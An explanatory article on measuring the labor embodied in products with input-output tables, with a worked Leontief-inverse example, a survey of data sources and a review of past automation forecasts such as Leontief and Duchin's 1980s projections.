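# Forecasting the automation of whole value chains with input-output accounts of embodied labor

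## What does it mean to count the labor embodied in a product?

The labor embodied in a product is the total hours people work at the firm that finishes it, at that firm's suppliers, at their suppliers, and so on back to the mine and the farm. Economists calculate it from input-output tables, which record how much each industry in a country or the world buys from every other. Statistical agencies use the result to estimate how many jobs a given kind of spending supports, and trade economists use it to work out whose labor a country consumes. It also matters for forecasts of automation, because it measures how much human work machines would have to take over before a product could be made and delivered without any.

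### Following a coat back to the mine

Adam Smith described the idea long before anyone could do the calculation. In *Of the Division of Labor*, the first chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), he named the people whose work went into a day laborer's coarse woollen coat. They included the shepherd, the workers who sorted, combed, dyed, spun and wove the wool and finished the cloth, and the merchants and carriers who moved the material between them. The dyer's drugs came by sea, so Smith also included shipbuilders, sailors, sailmakers and ropemakers. Even a tool as simple as the shepherd's shears required a miner, a furnace builder, a feller of timber, a charcoal burner, a brickmaker, a bricklayer, furnace workers, a millwright, a forger and a smith. Smith wrote that the number of people who had a small part in making the coat "exceeds all computation."

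Economists now call everything on Smith's list the coat's value chain. A value chain includes all the stages of production, in all firms and countries, that a finished product draws on. Los, Timmer and de Vries (2013), in *Globalization or Regionalization?*, use the example of a Porsche. They cite an estimate that producers in Germany added only 33 percent of the value of a luxury model. The car plant depends on parts makers, which depend in turn on metal fabricators and iron ore mines. Some of these suppliers are in Germany and others are abroad.

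The word "chain" is a little misleading, because industries buy from one another in loops. Wassily Leontief, the economist who built the first modern input-output tables, pointed out in *Input-Output Economics* (1951) that carmakers buy glass, glassmakers buy fuel, and fuel producers buy cars, so the demand for glass depends in part on the glass industry's own need for fuel. Because of these loops, counting the labor embodied in a product takes more than adding up a list of inputs.

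A stage is one industry's or firm's contribution to a value chain. Weaving and dyeing, for example, are stages in making a coat. Each stage contains many tasks, the separate pieces of work that people or machines do. Smith's other famous example, the pin workshop, concerns tasks within a single stage. One man draws the wire, another straightens it, a third cuts it, and so on through about eighteen operations. Smith had seen ten men make more than 48,000 pins a day this way. He also noticed that people talk more about pins than coats because a visitor can see a whole pin workshop at once. A large trade has too many workers for one building, so an observer seldom sees more than one branch at a time.

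Direct labor is the hours people work at one stage of production per unit of that stage's output. Embodied labor is the direct labor plus the labor embodied in all the inputs. If a coat takes twenty hours of work in all, and the tailor does four of them, the tailor's direct labor is four hours and the coat's embodied labor is twenty.

The two can rank industries quite differently. The Economic Policy Institute's *Updated employment multipliers for the U.S. economy*, from a Washington think tank, compares a $1 million fall in demand for durable manufactured goods with the same fall in retail. The factories lose about two jobs and the shops about ten. But factories buy far more from other industries, so the loss in manufacturing spreads much further. (The institute's wider job counts run higher than embodied labor would, since they also take in jobs that depend on workers spending their wages.)

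The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) produces an official count. Its *Employment and Total Requirements Matrix* gives the number of jobs, direct and indirect, required across all industries to produce $1 million of a given industry's main product. BLS took the tables down on February 6, 2026, because of an error in the underlying data, and promised new ones with its next employment projections. The OECD's *Trade in Employment* database applies the method across borders to estimate how many jobs in one country depend on buyers in another.

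A loom weaves cloth for thousands of coats, so each coat embodies only a small share of the labor that built the loom. David Ricardo applied this reasoning to a pair of cotton stockings in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817). He counted only a portion of the labor that had built the ship that carried the cotton, the workshops and the machinery, and he observed that a durable tool passes on less of its value to each product than one that wears out quickly. Ricardo wanted to explain prices by labor, but counting embodied labor does not require accepting that theory, since the hours in a coat are the same whatever it sells for.

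### Hours, dollars and the final buyer

To avoid counting the same hour twice, the accounts assign every hour to something in final demand, meaning output that households, governments, investors or foreigners buy and do not use up in making other goods. The coat that the laborer buys is part of final demand, but the cloth that the tailor buys is not, so the accounts count the weaver's hours in the coat. For the whole world, the labor embodied in final demand therefore equals all the hours worked in the economy. Hickel, Hanbury Lemos and Barbour (2024), in *Unequal exchange of labour in the world economy*, put that total at 9.6 trillion hours in 2021, of which 2.1 trillion went into goods and services that crossed a border.

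Their results also show how much the choice of unit matters. Workers in the emerging and developing economies did 90 percent of those hours but received 21 percent of the world's income, so measuring labor by pay would make them look like minor contributors to products that they mostly make. But an hour of a shepherd's work counts the same as an hour of an engineer's unless the compiler separates them by skill, as Hickel and colleagues do. Their *Author Correction* (2026) corrects two charts that showed current instead of constant euros, an error that did not affect the hours.

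Labor share is the part of the value of output that is paid to workers, and it is the money counterpart of embodied labor. If wages along the whole chain come to $55 of a $100 coat, the labor share is 55 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put the United States share at 53.8 percent in the fourth quarter of 2025. By the second quarter of 2026 it had fallen to 52.8 percent, the lowest on record (*Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). Embodied labor can change while labor share does not, as when the hours in a coat halve, hourly pay doubles and the price stays the same.

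### Automation, assistance and exposure

A machine automates a task when it does the whole task without a person taking part. It assists when a person does the work with its help or checks its work. Smith tells a story, probably too neat to be true, about a boy who had to open and shut a valve on an early steam engine each time the piston moved. He tied a string from the valve's handle to another part of the machine and went off to play. The string automated that task, but somebody still had to feed the fire.

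Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for AI in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. In their example, a data scientist's job has five steps: define the business question, fetch the data, build the analysis, draft a report and present it. The worker might hand the three middle steps to an AI system and check only the draft. AI has then automated the fetching and the analysis, because nobody checks them separately, but it has only assisted with, or "augmented", the draft. The worker does the other two steps by hand.

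Exposure is the share of an occupation's or industry's work that a technology could do or greatly speed up. If the data scientist's five steps took equal time and AI could do three of them, the job's exposure would be 60 percent. It would still be 60 percent if the employer didn't use AI because it was too expensive or unreliable, or because the employer had never thought of using it. Demirer and colleagues therefore use human ratings to measure what AI could do, and usage data from the AI company Anthropic to measure what people actually have it do.

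The last term is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another when their relative prices change. A tailor who finds linen thread expensive can sew with cotton thread, so the elasticity between the two is high. A coat needs thread and cloth in fixed proportions, so cheaper thread doesn't let him use less cloth, and the elasticity between them is zero. When the elasticity is between zero and one, the inputs are complements, and if one gets cheaper, the buyer spends a larger share of the budget on the other.

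### Why a score for one stage cannot settle the forecast

If a robot did all of the tailor's work on the twenty-hour coat, direct labor at the last stage would fall from four hours to zero, and a table of occupations would show tailors as fully exposed. The coat would still require sixteen hours of work, plus a little more from the people who build and repair the robot. Those hours are the remaining embodied labor, the labor left in a product after machines take over the work they can do at each stage.

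Firms can make a product without people only if every stage of its value chain can run without people. A bottleneck stage is one that still needs people and whose output the rest of the chain cannot do without. Even a small stage can be a bottleneck. If shearing the sheep took ten minutes per coat and no machine could do it, the coat would still need a shearer after machines had taken over everything else.

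A forecast of when the labor in a coat will fall by, say, half is easy to confuse with a forecast of when it will reach zero. For the first forecast, each stage counts in proportion to its hours, so the big stages matter most. The second depends only on the stage that is hardest to automate, however few its hours. A score for one occupation is not enough for either forecast because it leaves out every other stage. An average of scores over the whole chain can help with the first but may badly mislead about the second, since a chain that is 95 percent exposed might be one year or fifty years from running without people.

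The same reasoning applies within a single firm. Demirer and colleagues assume that a firm must complete every step to produce a unit of output. They warn that when steps depend on one another, the share of exposed steps can be a poor guide to what happens to an occupation. In the case of the coat, the interdependent steps are spread across dozens of firms.

### Where the labor row came from

Leontief made Smith's computation possible by grouping an economy's transactions by industry instead of tracking individual people, so that a single table could hold them. Each row of the table lists an industry's sales to all the others, and each column lists an industry's purchases. One industry's purchase is another's sale, so the sales and purchase figures can be checked against each other.

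Leontief studied in St. Petersburg and Berlin and worked in Kiel before moving to the United States in 1931 and to Harvard soon after, as Bjerkholt describes in detail in *Wassily Leontief and the discovery of the input-output approach* (2016). He modeled his tables on the *tableau économique* of François Quesnay, an 18th-century French economist who had used invented numbers to show how spending circulated among social classes, but Leontief wanted to use real data. His first tables covered the United States in 1919 and 1929 and had 44 sectors, according to Kohli's *The Leontief-BLS partnership* (2001). He had no usable accounts for wholesale and retail trade, banking, government and most transport, and he put about a fifth of gross output into a sector called "undistributed."

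Those tables recorded labor only in dollars, as wages and salaries. In 1929 the automobile industry paid $871 million in wages and salaries and bought $548 million of goods from one of the iron and steel sectors. The steelworkers' pay was in a different column, so anyone counting the labor behind a car had to look there too. The result was still a sum of money, which cannot distinguish one worker earning $2,000 a year from two earning $1,000 each.

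In 1941 the head of BLS asked Congress for $96,500 to study what would happen to the economy when war production stopped. The Bureau hired Leontief and opened an office in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where work began on a table for 1939. The Bureau needed to estimate how many people would lose their jobs when the government stopped buying planes and tanks. It could not do this from wages in dollars, so the 1939 table measured labor in employee-years. Kohli, in *Leontief and the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 1941-54*, calls this change of unit a significant departure from Leontief's earlier practice. The table also made government a separate sector, so that analysts could change military spending and follow the effect on jobs, which the Bureau soon did in its postwar employment forecasts.

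In 1945 Jerome Cornfield, a BLS statistician, used the 1939 table to count the jobs that depended on American exports. By Kohli's account, it was the first article from a government agency on the labor embodied, directly and indirectly, in traded goods. Cornfield found that most of the direct jobs were, as one would expect, in metal fabrication, vehicles and machinery, and fuel and power, while most of the indirect jobs were in trade, transportation and services.

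Two decisions from those years still shape what the numbers mean. Leontief assumed that each industry uses its inputs in fixed proportions to its output, an elasticity of substitution of zero. He did not believe this was always true of real factories, but he could take the proportions directly from the available statistics, while a more flexible form would have needed estimates he did not trust. Marvin Hoffenberg at BLS moved purchases of buildings and equipment out of the transactions between industries and into a separate investment column, since a bakery that bakes more bread needs more flour but not necessarily more ovens. As a result, the simplest modern count leaves out the labor in Ricardo's ship and Smith's shears, and an analyst who wants it has to add it back.

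### Scoring tasks and tracing chains

Forecasters of automation can take two approaches. In the more common one, researchers list the tasks of an occupation, rate whether a machine could do each, and combine the ratings into an exposure score. This gives useful detail, since machines take over particular tasks and not whole industries, but the score leaves out labor at a firm's suppliers. In the other approach, researchers take the direct labor at every stage of the value chain, remove what machines could do there, and add up what remains in the finished product. They still need task scores, because an input-output table holds no information about what machines can do. The tables also average over all the firms in an industry and arrive late. Leontief conceded that a table would "always be an historical document"; the one for 1939 was not complete until 1944.

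Whether tracing is useful depends first on how much it adds. If an industry's suppliers were about as exposed to automation as the industry itself, the chain figure would hardly differ from the plain score. Another question is whether a few stages that still need people limit the whole economy or whether buyers and firms find ways around them, which depends mostly on the elasticity of substitution. A chain runs without people only once every stage does, so forecasting when that will happen means considering the order in which stages are automated. There is historical evidence on that order, because people have been mechanizing the production of coats and many other goods since Adam Smith's time.

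## How is embodied labor calculated?

The calculation requires each industry's direct labor and its input coefficients, which are the amounts of every industry's output used to make one unit of its own. Both come from ordinary business statistics, such as how many people a mill employs and how much wool it buys. The calculation is difficult because industries supply one another in loops, so nobody can finish the sum for one product before starting on the others.

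### Solving every industry at once

The way around this is to apply one rule to every industry and solve the resulting equations together. The labor embodied in a unit of a product equals the hours people work at the last stage of production plus, for each input, the amount used times the labor embodied in a unit of that input.

In symbols, let lⱼ be the direct labor of industry j, let aᵢⱼ be the amount of industry i's output that industry j needs per unit, and let λⱼ be the embodied labor in a unit of j's product. With n industries, the rule is

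λⱼ = lⱼ + λ₁a₁ⱼ + λ₂a₂ⱼ + … + λₙaₙⱼ

There is one equation for each industry and one unknown in each, so the number of equations matches the number of unknowns. Writing the direct labor figures as a row l, the embodied labor figures as a row λ, and the input coefficients as a square table A (suppliers down the side, buyers across the top) turns the n equations into one:

λ = l + λA

Moving λA to the left side gives λ(I − A) = l. Here I is the identity matrix, which does the job in matrix arithmetic that the number one does in ordinary arithmetic. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of I − A gives the formula:

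λ = l(I − A)⁻¹

The matrix (I − A)⁻¹ is the Leontief inverse. Its entry in row i and column j is the total output that industry i must produce, directly and indirectly, to meet one unit of final demand for product j. The formula multiplies each industry's total output by the hours of labor that industry needs per unit of output.

### A worked example

Take an economy with three industries. The numbers are invented, and "machines" here means the machines that a year's production wears out.

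| Needed per unit of output | Materials | Machines | Finished good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Machines | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Direct labor (hours) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Materials and machines form a loop, so their two equations need solving together:

λ(materials) = 0.2 + 0.1 × λ(machines)

λ(machines) = 0.5 + 0.3 × λ(materials)

Putting the equation for machines into the one for materials gives λ(materials) = 0.25 + 0.03 × λ(materials), so λ(materials) = 0.25 / 0.97, or about 0.258 hours. Machines then embody 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.258, or about 0.577 hours. The finished good embodies 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.258 + 0.2 × 0.577, or about 0.519 hours.

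The Leontief inverse shows where people work those hours. For this economy it is:

| Total output required per unit of final demand | Materials | Machines | Finished good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | 1.031 | 0.309 | 0.474 |
| Machines | 0.103 | 1.031 | 0.247 |
| Finished good | 0 | 0 | 1 |

One finished good requires 0.474 units of materials, of which its maker buys 0.4 and the rest is used to make machines. At 0.2 hours of labor a unit, the materials take 0.095 hours. The 0.247 machines take 0.124 hours, and the last stage takes 0.3. The last stage accounts for 58 percent of the finished good's embodied labor, materials for 18 percent and machines for 24 percent.

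The same total comes from following the orders backward, one round of suppliers at a time.

| Round | Materials ordered | Machines ordered | Hours | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last stage | | | 0.3000 | 0.3000 |
| Its suppliers | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1800 | 0.4800 |
| Their suppliers | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.0320 | 0.5120 |
| Next round | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.0054 | 0.5174 |
| Next round | 0.0018 | 0.0012 | 0.0010 | 0.5184 |

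The rounds never end, but they shrink quickly, and the total settles at 0.5186. In symbols, each round multiplies by A once more:

λ = l + lA + lA² + lA³ + …

Multiplying I + A + A² + … + Aᵏ by I − A leaves I − Aᵏ⁺¹. As k grows, Aᵏ⁺¹ shrinks to zero, provided that the economy does not use up more than it makes, so the infinite sum equals the earlier formula. An economy that needed more than a ton of steel, directly and indirectly, to produce a ton of steel could not sustain its steel production, and the formula would not apply to it.

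### When the total is zero

Embodied labor is zero only if direct labor is zero at every stage the product draws on. To prove it, write L for the Leontief inverse and spell out the formula for product j:

λⱼ = l₁L₁ⱼ + l₂L₂ⱼ + … + lₙLₙⱼ

No industry works negative hours or uses a negative amount of an input, so every entry in l and A is zero or more, and so is every entry in the powers of A and their sum, L. Each term on the right is therefore zero or more, and the terms can add up to zero only if every one of them is zero. This means that for each industry i, either lᵢ or Lᵢⱼ is zero. Lᵢⱼ is zero only when industry i supplies nothing to product j in any round, which means that it is not in the value chain. So if the sum is zero, every industry in the chain has zero direct labor. Conversely, if every industry in the chain has zero direct labor, every term is zero, and so is the sum.

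If robots take over all the work of making materials and the finished good, but people still build machines, the finished good embodies 0.124 hours of labor, 24 percent of what it did before. If its maker also stops using machines, the good still embodies about 0.02 hours, because the firms that supply its materials use machines.

Loops in the supply chain spread this effect widely. In the example, materials and machines are inputs to each other, so human work in either industry adds to the embodied labor of both. Nearly all real industries buy electricity, freight and repairs, so one common supplier that still needs people is enough to keep embodied labor above zero almost everywhere. The proof is only about whether embodied labor is exactly zero, though. It doesn't limit how small the remainder can get, and a product with four seconds of embodied labor is automated for most purposes.

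### Hours or pay, home or abroad

Several choices change the answer, sometimes by a lot, including whether to count hours or pay. To count pay, the analyst replaces each industry's hours per unit with its wage bill per unit and keeps the rest of the formula the same. If machine builders in the example earn $40 an hour and everyone else earns $20, the finished good embodies $12.85 of pay. Machine builders work 24 percent of the hours but receive 39 percent of the pay. Hours are the better measure for a forecaster interested in people's time, and pay is better for one interested in what a firm would save by automating.

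The number of jobs per million dollars of spending depends on how labor-intensive the work is, how much of the spending stays in the country, and how much the jobs pay, according to *The Employment Impacts of Cuts to Federal Spending* (Peltier 2025), a study for Brown University's Costs of War project. A well-paid industry has fewer jobs per dollar than a badly paid one even if both use the same hours per unit of output. Inflation also lowers the count, which is why the Bureau of Labor Statistics has published its tables in both current and constant dollars.

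Foreign workers' labor is counted in a world table but not in a domestic one. If the example country imports all its materials, a domestic table gives 0.40 hours in the finished good (0.3 at the last stage and 0.1 in machines) and leaves out the remaining 0.12. The gap matters most for small countries that trade heavily. Bontadini, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Exposure to Digital Automation and Jobs in Global Value Chains*, computed the share of each country's jobs that depends on foreign buyers. It was almost one in four in small open economies such as Belgium, Estonia and Vietnam, and much smaller in the United States and China.

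Bontadini and colleagues use a different formula that gives the same total. They split each dollar of final output among the industries and countries that added value to it, then multiply each piece by the jobs per dollar of value added there. The pieces always sum to one dollar, which makes changes over time easier to interpret. Employment can change because each worker produces more, because a country's industries add a larger or smaller share of the value, or because people buy more. The size of each effect depends on whether the other two factors are held at their starting or final levels, so they calculate it both ways and take the average. Between 2012 and 2019, growth in demand consistently added jobs, and growth in productivity removed them in almost every industry.

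To split embodied labor by occupation, the analyst replaces the single labor row with one row for each occupation, such as hours of truck driving or accounting per unit of output. Multiplying these rows by the Leontief inverse gives the hours of each occupation that a product embodies. The OECD's *Measuring employment in global value chains by workforce characteristics* describes a database of this kind for 43 countries, which combines labor force surveys with the OECD's existing counts and also splits workers by education, age and gender. Any forecast that rates machines by what occupations do needs this split. The split carries over any errors in the surveys and assigns the same mix of workers to every product of an industry.

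### The labor that built the machines

The largest choice is how to treat buildings and equipment, which American input-output accounts record as investment, not in the matrix A. If the example followed that practice, the machine row would disappear and the finished good would embody 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.38 hours of labor, 27 percent less than before.

This also weakens the zero-labor result, which covers only the stages that A contains. If A leaves out machines, replacing all workers in the materials and finished-good industries with robots would bring the calculated total to zero, even though people would still build 0.247 machines for every finished good. A forecaster who used the standard tables without correcting them could therefore wrongly conclude that the whole chain needed no workers.

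The Economic Policy Institute corrected the American figures to include the labor needed to replace worn-out buildings and equipment. It treated the share of each industry's output that goes to owners of capital as spending on replacement, assigned 40 percent of it to construction and 60 percent to equipment makers, and counted the jobs behind both. The method probably counts too many jobs, because owners' income includes profit as well as the cost of wear. That seems to be why the institute finds 4,375 supplier jobs per 100 direct jobs at firms that license out patents, trademarks and similar assets, even though those firms have little equipment to wear out.

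Luigi Pasinetti developed the fullest theory of this calculation. He grouped the economy by final product instead of by industry, so that each "vertically integrated sector", in effect a value chain, contains all the labor and capital behind one product. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, he showed that a simple algebraic operation turns the labor coefficients of an input-output table into those of his sectors. That early model assumed that labor alone makes capital goods. *The Notion of Vertical Integration in Economic Analysis* (Pasinetti, 1973) handled the realistic case, in which machines help to make machines, by including the labor needed to replace the capital goods that production wears out. The 0.519 hours in the example includes this replacement labor.

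In his later work, a "vertically hyper-integrated" sector also includes the workers who build the additional machines needed when demand for a product grows. Suppose that output of the finished good grows 5 percent a year, and that firms must have their materials and machines on hand before each year begins. Suppliers must then make 5 percent more of every input than the current year uses up, so 1.05A replaces A in the formula and embodied labor rises to 0.532 hours. At 30 percent growth, it rises to 0.603 hours. Counting only replacement therefore understates the labor behind any product whose makers are expanding fast.

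Few researchers have used this second definition with real data. Garbellini argues that empirical studies from the 1980s onward relied on the 1973 paper and so missed the main analytical feature of Pasinetti's later theory. Garbellini and Wirkierman worked out how to compute both versions from official tables and applied the method to Italy from 1999 to 2007. They found that production became more mechanized and that only 60 percent of productivity growth went into real wages.

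### The tables now available

For the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics combines two tables for each year. A "use" table records the products that each industry buys. A "make" table records which industries produce each product, which is necessary because many firms make some goods that belong to another industry. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* handbook gives the formula as

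g = D(I − BD)⁻¹e

where e is final demand by product, B is the use table per dollar of industry output, D is the make table as shares of each product, and g is the output that every industry must produce. BD does the work of A. Multiplying each industry's output by its jobs per dollar gives the employment requirements matrix.

The handbook also explains how to divide a retail price between industries. When a customer pays $20 for a sweater, the accounts assign $10 to textiles and $10 to the shop's markup. Assigning the whole $20 to textiles would count too many mill workers and too few shop assistants.

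The job counts come from two surveys. The survey of employers counts jobs, so a person with two jobs appears twice. For farm workers and the self-employed, the Bureau uses a survey of households, which counts people, and assumes that each of them has one job.

The Bureau withdrew its matrix in February 2026, so the best published illustration is the Economic Policy Institute's 2019 calculation from an earlier edition. By that calculation, $1 million of final demand for motor vehicles supports 0.50 jobs in the car factories and 4.71 among their suppliers, including suppliers that replace worn-out buildings and equipment. Less than a tenth of these 5.21 jobs are in the industry that finishes the car. The same amount of demand for clothing supports 3.50 direct jobs and 5.89 supplier jobs.

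Services can look very different. Peltier used IMPLAN, a commercial input-output model, with American data for 2023. For every $1 million spent on education she found 11.39 direct jobs and 1.77 in the supply chain. Halving direct labor would thus remove about 43 percent of the jobs behind a dollar of schooling. In car factories it would remove about 5 percent of the jobs behind a dollar spent on cars, so a forecast that looked only at the assembly plant would miss nearly all the work. (The two sources use different years and methods, so small differences between their figures mean little.)

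Researchers need a world input-output table for chains that cross borders. Yamano, Webb and Keeble, in *OECD Inter-Country Input-Output Database 2025 edition*, describe one that includes more than 80 economies for every year from 1995 to 2022. The OECD's Trade in Employment database builds on these tables. Its 2023 edition covers 45 industries up to 2020, and a companion dataset gives figures for workers' pay.

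The World Input-Output Database (WIOD) was the standard source for much of the research on value chains. Its 2016 release covers 43 countries and 56 industries, with matching accounts of hours and pay, but its data end in 2014. EXIOBASE, used mainly to study environmental impacts, has far more product detail. The International Input-Output Association (IIOA) lists it as covering 43 countries and five wider regions, with 200 products, 163 industries and employment at three skill levels. More recent tables include less labor data. According to R-universe (2026), a repository of statistical software, the European Union's FIGARO tables reach 2023 and some versions of the Asian Development Bank's tables reach 2024.

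No single source combines data on hours, occupations and narrow industries for a recent year. Most studies take the flows between industries from one source and add a labor row from another, which requires matching two lists of industries that rarely agree.

### Labor's share of the final price

When the labor row holds pay per dollar of output, the formula gives the labor share of a final product. Akos Valentinyi and Berthold Herrendorf made the standard estimates for the United States in *Measuring Factor Income Shares at the Sectoral Level* (2008), using the 1997 tables. They found a labor share of about two thirds for final output overall, under half for agricultural products, where a large part of the income goes to land, and about four fifths for construction.

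*Slicing Up Global Value Chains* (2014), by Marcel Timmer and colleagues, uses the world input-output tables in WIOD to trace the final value of manufactured goods. The share going to workers across the whole chain fell from about 59 percent in 1995 to about 53 percent in 2008. The share going to workers with low and medium levels of education fell, while the share going to highly educated workers rose slightly.

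These percentages depend on how statisticians treat the income of self-employed people. A shopkeeper's income is partly pay and partly a return on the shop, and no survey separates the two. The method used to divide them can change a country's labor share by several percentage points, so it is safest to compare figures from the same study.

### What the calculation assumes

The method requires few assumptions when it describes a single year, because its coefficients are that year's purchases divided by that year's output. Estimating what would happen if something changed requires stronger assumptions.

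The formula then relies on Leontief's assumption that industries use inputs in fixed proportions. Suppose robots take over the whole machine-building industry in the example. With fixed coefficients, the finished good's embodied labor falls from 0.519 hours to 0.395. But machines would probably get cheaper, and the maker of the finished good might respond by using twice as many and cutting its own labor from 0.3 hours to 0.1. Embodied labor would then be 0.207 hours, about half the fixed-coefficient estimate. The formula can also underestimate embodied labor, if cheaper machines lead a firm to buy more of some input that people still make.

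Fixed coefficients also assume that each additional unit of output needs the same inputs as the average unit. A car company that makes 1 percent more cars needs 1 percent more steel but probably no more designers, so an additional car supports fewer jobs than the average car.

The tables represent each industry by the average technology of its firms. The OECD has found this too crude in places, so its tables for China and Mexico separate factories that process imported parts for export from the rest. The tables also allocate an industry's labor in proportion to price, so they assign a $1,000 coat twenty times the labor of a $50 coat, though part of the price difference may be due to the brand.

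Broad industry categories can also hide the full automation of individual products. "Apparel, leather, and allied products" includes both highly mechanized sock factories and shoemakers who work by hand. Its average direct labor would stay above zero as long as any shoemakers remained, even if sock production had needed no workers for years. A product's own suppliers may also be much more or less automated than the industry averages used to represent them.

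Finally, the tables are old. The Bureau of Labor Statistics starts with annual data that has little detail, fills in the detail from an earlier benchmark, and adjusts the result until rows and columns agree. Some of the data that looks new is therefore an older pattern scaled to new totals. The newest OECD table covers 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30 of that year, so the table contains almost nothing about how firms have used AI since.

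Updating the labor row by extrapolation doesn't solve this. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), which run to 2035, assume that productivity will grow roughly as it has in the past. The Bureau warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster than that, and says it has no data on how AI's effects on productivity will differ between industries. A forecaster needs to know those differences, and earlier guesses at future coefficients were often wrong.

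## How did earlier input-output forecasts of automation turn out?

Economists have used input-output tables to forecast employment since the 1940s, and the target dates of several forecasts have now passed. The forecasters were often right about the direction of change and wrong about its size. Most of the large errors came from their assumptions about technology and demand.

### Steel and jobs after the war

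In 1945 the US Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion asked the Bureau of Labor Statistics about postwar demand for capital goods. Many people expected another depression and thought steel mills would stand partly idle without wartime orders for tanks and battleships. The Bureau's 1939 table showed how much steel went into cars and buildings. Assuming that construction postponed during the war would go ahead, the Bureau concluded that the mills might have too little capacity. In 1950 the mills made about 97 million tons of steel, more than in any year of the war.

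In 1947 three of the Bureau's economists, Jerome Cornfield, Duane Evans and Marvin Hoffenberg, published projections of the whole 1950 economy. They adjusted the 1939 input coefficients for expected changes in technology and made assumptions about what households, investors, government and foreigners would buy. They projected 34.4 million private nonfarm jobs, short of the 39.0 million needed for full employment. According to a later history that Kohli cites, the Bureau's projections were the only ones of the period that did not predict a depression.

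No depression came, and the success won input-output analysis many supporters in government and industry. But the Bureau's payroll survey shows about 39 million private nonfarm jobs in 1950, so the projection was roughly 12 percent too low. It was presented only as what followed from its assumptions, not as an unconditional forecast. As Kohli points out, the result depended on assumptions about demand and productivity as well as on the input-output table.

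### Leontief and Duchin on computers

Leontief returned to the subject in a 1982 *Scientific American* essay, arguing that computers were taking over mental work as earlier machines had taken over muscular work, and that human labor would lose its place as the main factor of production. At about the same time, he compared workers to horses, which farmers had replaced with tractors. According to Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), a blog post on the essay, US unemployment did not show the steady rise he had feared, though wage inequality did increase.

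His quantitative forecast was milder. With Faye Duchin, an economist at New York University, he published *The Impacts of Automation on Employment, 1963-2000* in 1984 and a book, *The Future Impact of Automation on Workers*, in 1986. They changed the coefficients of the industries that would make or use robots, computers, computer-controlled machine tools, electronic office equipment and electronic teaching devices.

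Their model had four linked matrices: materials and services used up in production, equipment needed to expand, equipment needed to replace what wears out, and labor in 53 occupations. When an industry's output grew, it bought more equipment, which created work for the industries that built it. The model therefore counted the labor of building machines, which the standard American tables leave out. They took final demand from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' forecast and added investment in computers.

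They ran four scenarios:

- S1 had no automation or other technical change after 1980.
- S2 had gradual adoption of computer-based technology.
- S3 had faster adoption.
- S4 kept S3's technology and mix of demand but reduced total demand until there were just enough workers to meet it.

Leontief and Duchin needed scenario S4 because the other three scenarios all required more workers than the country was likely to have. They concluded that automation would not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000 if the economy made a smooth transition to the new technology.

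Hunt and Hunt (1986), in *Clerical Employment and Technological Change*, took these figures from S4:

| Occupation | 1982 (millions) | 1995 (millions) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 16.3 | 25.9 | +58.7% |
| Managers | 11.2 | 12.5 | +11.3% |
| Clerical workers | 18.0 | 17.8 | −1.4% |
| Service workers | 12.9 | 20.0 | +55.1% |
| Farmers and farm workers | 3.3 | 4.8 | +45.6% |
| All occupations | 107.3 | 143.8 | +34.0% |

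Leontief and Duchin forecast that clerical work would lose a quarter of a million jobs. It would have gained about 6 million if it had kept pace with total employment. They forecast that office machine operators would lose 72 percent of their jobs, bank tellers 18 percent and secretaries 7 percent. Cashiers would gain 39 percent, because Leontief and Duchin expected computers to have little effect on cashiers' work.

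### What happened by 2000

Unemployment in the United States averaged 4.0 percent in 2000, so the general conclusion held up. This was not a severe test, though, because S4 was built to match jobs to workers.

Leontief and Duchin expected clerical employment to fall slightly by 1995, but the Bureau's household survey counted about 16.4 million people in administrative support jobs in 1983 and about 18.7 million in 2000. The survey's category excludes cashiers, who were counted as clerical in the forecast. Including them would make the growth slightly faster. Leontief and Duchin were right that clerical work's share of employment would fall. Total employment grew by about 34 percent between 1983 and 2000, while administrative support grew by about 14 percent.

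Hunt and Hunt, who criticized the forecasts, were not quite right either. In an earlier report with the same title, they found it very hard to believe that clerical jobs could grow much more slowly than other jobs over the following decade.

The largest error was in farming. Leontief and Duchin projected that farm employment would rise by nearly half in 13 years, but the survey counted about 3.7 million people in farming, forestry and fishing in 1983 and about 3.4 million in 2000.

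### Why farm work seemed to boom

H. Allan Hunt and Timothy Hunt, economists at the Upjohn Institute, explained the farm figure in 1986. Leontief and Duchin had assumed no technical change except in computers. Farm workers had been getting more productive for decades because of better tractors, seeds and fertilizer, but in the model the labor needed for a ton of wheat hardly changed after 1980. Since the Bureau expected people to buy more food, the model projected many more farm workers. The same thing happened with bakers and truck drivers. The Hunts wrote that "no one really predicts such a result."

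The assumption also weakens the finding about unemployment. The Bureau had based its demand forecast on productivity growing nearly everywhere. Producing that much with mostly frozen technology takes more workers than exist, so the labor shortage in S1, S2 and S3 was partly an artifact of the assumption. Automation had to offset that shortage before it could cause unemployment.

The Hunts' other main objection was to the numbers for particular machines. Leontief and Duchin assumed that word processors would affect all of a typist's work and save 80 percent of the time, and that 70 percent of typists would have one by 1990. Multiplying these figures gives a 56 percent cut in typists' hours per unit of output. The 80 percent matched the most optimistic source Leontief and Duchin cited, a trade magazine article. Their other sources reported savings of 20 percent in a research organization and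 up to 50 percent elsewhere, including in a Wall Street law firm. With 20 percent in place of 80, the cut would have been 14 percent.

Leontief and Duchin assumed that 24 percent of secretaries typed full time and the rest spent a fifth of their time typing. On these assumptions, typing took up 39 percent of secretaries' time, and the cut in their hours comes to 22 percent. At the lowest estimate of the savings, the cut would be about 5 percent.

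They also assumed that word processors would create no lasting new work. The Hunts thought this untenable, since people ask for more drafts when documents are easy to revise, and offices send more form letters. They added that an office with a single secretary would probably keep her even if she typed twice as fast. They had some evidence for their view, since clerical workers' share of the jobs within industries rose slightly on average between 1972 and 1982, when computers were already spreading, though it fell in finance.

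### Austria, Canada and Germany

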